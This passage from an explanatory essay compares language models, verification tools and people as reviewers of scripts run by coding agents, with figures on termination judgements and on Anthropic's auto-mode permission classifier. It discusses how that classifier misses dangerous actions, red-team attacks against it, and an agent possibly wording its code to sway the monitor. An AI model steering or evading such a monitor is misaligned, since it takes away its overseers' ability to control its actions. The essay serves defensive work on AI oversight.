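| "Always stops" | +2 | −32 |
| "Can run forever", with a valid witness | −16 | +1 |
| "Can run forever", without a valid witness | −16 | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

One wrong "always stops" answer therefore cancels sixteen correct ones. The total weights four categories of program equally, and the highest possible score is 4,079.

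Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. The first used a single answer drawn at random. The second drew ten answers and accepted a verdict only if all those other than "unknown" agreed; otherwise, the result was "unknown".

| Model or tool | Score with one answer | Score with ten unanimous answers | Share without a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
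| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| AProVE (verification tool) | 2,219 | | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

With the unanimity rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below only PROTON, the tool that won the category. Both are general-purpose models with no special training for the task. The rule helped the weaker models most. With single answers, GPT-4o scored far below 0, which is what a program that always replies "unknown" would score.

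This is a good reason for a reviewer to let a model abstain. But requiring unanimity removes only the mistakes a model makes some of the time. All ten answers come from the same model, so an error it makes consistently gets through.

The models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to stop averaged about 13,500 tokens, while those it correctly judged to stop averaged about 4,400. GPT-5 made almost no errors on the groups of programs that test loops, arrays or recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs.

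### A verdict without a proof

The models were much better at recognising endless loops than at proving them. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" verdicts came with a valid witness, compared with 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Bad formatting explains little of this, since it affected none of GPT-5's graphs and about 5% of Claude's. Most of the rejected graphs were well formed but described a path that UAutomizer could not confirm.

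These figures may be somewhat too low, because Sultan and colleagues used one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does. The format of the answer also affects the results. On 40 short programs, Claude produced a correct graph in 80% of attempts, but in 87% it stated exactly which inputs make the program run forever, for example "`x` is negative and `y` is 0". On 40 programs with products or squares, it stated the inputs correctly in 77% of attempts. However, the researchers marked these statements against answers that people had worked out by hand, which a reviewer with a new script does not have.

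If a verdict comes with a valid proof, it doesn't matter how the model found it. Without one, the reviewer is relying on the model's record with other programs. That may be acceptable for a refusal, where a mistake is only a false alarm, but it is riskier for a clearance. If the rule is that every script must stop, the verdict that clears a script is "always stops", and the test required no proof for that verdict. The 41% therefore measures how well models could justify refusals and is not evidence that they could justify clearances.

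The comparison with the tools is also rough. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware and needed ten answers each for their best scores. The programs are public, so the models may have seen some during training, though Sultan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that memorisation explains the results. They didn't test programs rewritten to mislead a model, and how a model handles those matters more to a reviewer than its rank in a competition. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

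### How carefully do people approve commands?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic has since built *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared a language-model classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%),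 and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%, which was even worse than their rate on the rest. Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little.

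The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, not the same person over time. Still, they fit the explanation that people stop reading requests when nearly all of them are harmless.

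The 13.6% figure is not a reliable general measure of human judgment. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. Most importantly, the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

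Anthropic had earlier published false-alarm figures from other tests. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check, with written reasoning, on whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions allowed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks allowed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
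| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits.

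In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The agent might also persuade the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. This is sensible, but the agent could still influence the classifier through the way it words its code.

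Changing a classifier can create new misses, too. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On new attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because someone who checks two important changes a day may read them far more carefully than someone who faces two hundred requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of single actions. This suggests that people engage when there is something worth deciding, although plans may also need correcting more often.

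Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about some shell command. For these users, the classifier checks actions that nobody was reviewing.

### Putting the analyser first

The three reviewers don't give the same kind of assurance:

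| Who cleared the script | When the clearance can be a miss |
|---|---|
| A sound analyser | Only if its description of the language, the libraries or the machine is wrong |
| A language model | On any script, and more often if the author looks for wording that gets past it |
| A person | On any script, and probably more often after many routine requests |

It therefore makes sense to use the analyser wherever it can give an answer, and to ask a model only about the remaining scripts. The benefit is easy to misjudge, however. Take the earlier example of 10,000 scripts, 100 of them harmful, and a sound analyser that fails to clear 20% of the harmless ones. Suppose a model misses 10% of harmful scripts and refuses 1% of harmless ones. (These rates are again invented.)

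| Arrangement | Scripts the model reads | Harmful scripts cleared | Harmless scripts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser only | 0 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Model only | 10,000 | 10 | 99 |
| Analyser, then model | 2,080 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, if the analyser also proves 60 violations | 2,020 | 4 | 20 |

Running the analyser before the model reduces work and false alarms, but by itself it doesn't prevent any misses. A sound analyser clears none of the harmful scripts, so all 100 still reach the model. To reduce misses, the analyser must also prove that some scripts break the rule, for example by finding an input that leads to a forbidden deletion, and reject those scripts before they reach the model. The model may also do worse on the remaining scripts than its overall record suggests, because the analyser has already dealt with the easy ones.

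In the last arrangement, the model refuses 56 scripts, 36 of them harmful. At two minutes each, a person could check these in under two hours, compared with 69 hours for everything the analyser couldn't clear. The person also has more reason to pay attention, because most of these scripts are harmful.

Claude Code follows a similar order. Fixed rules approve edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier judges the rest, and the user takes over after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But the fixed rules are not a sound analyser for a restriction like "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`". Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad user permissions, which auto mode suspends, will always be incomplete.

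A model can also check scripts that the analyser has cleared, provided it can only flag problems. The analyser may have shown that the report script deletes nothing outside `/srv/reports`, but not that the user wanted to send a list of file names to another machine. If the model flags this, the reviewer can ask the user, and even if the model misses it, the script still follows the rule about deletions.

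When the analyser can't settle a script, the reviewer can ask the model for a reason that the analyser can check, instead of a verdict. This reason serves the same purpose as a checkable statement that an author attaches to a loop. If it is false, the script only remains undecided.
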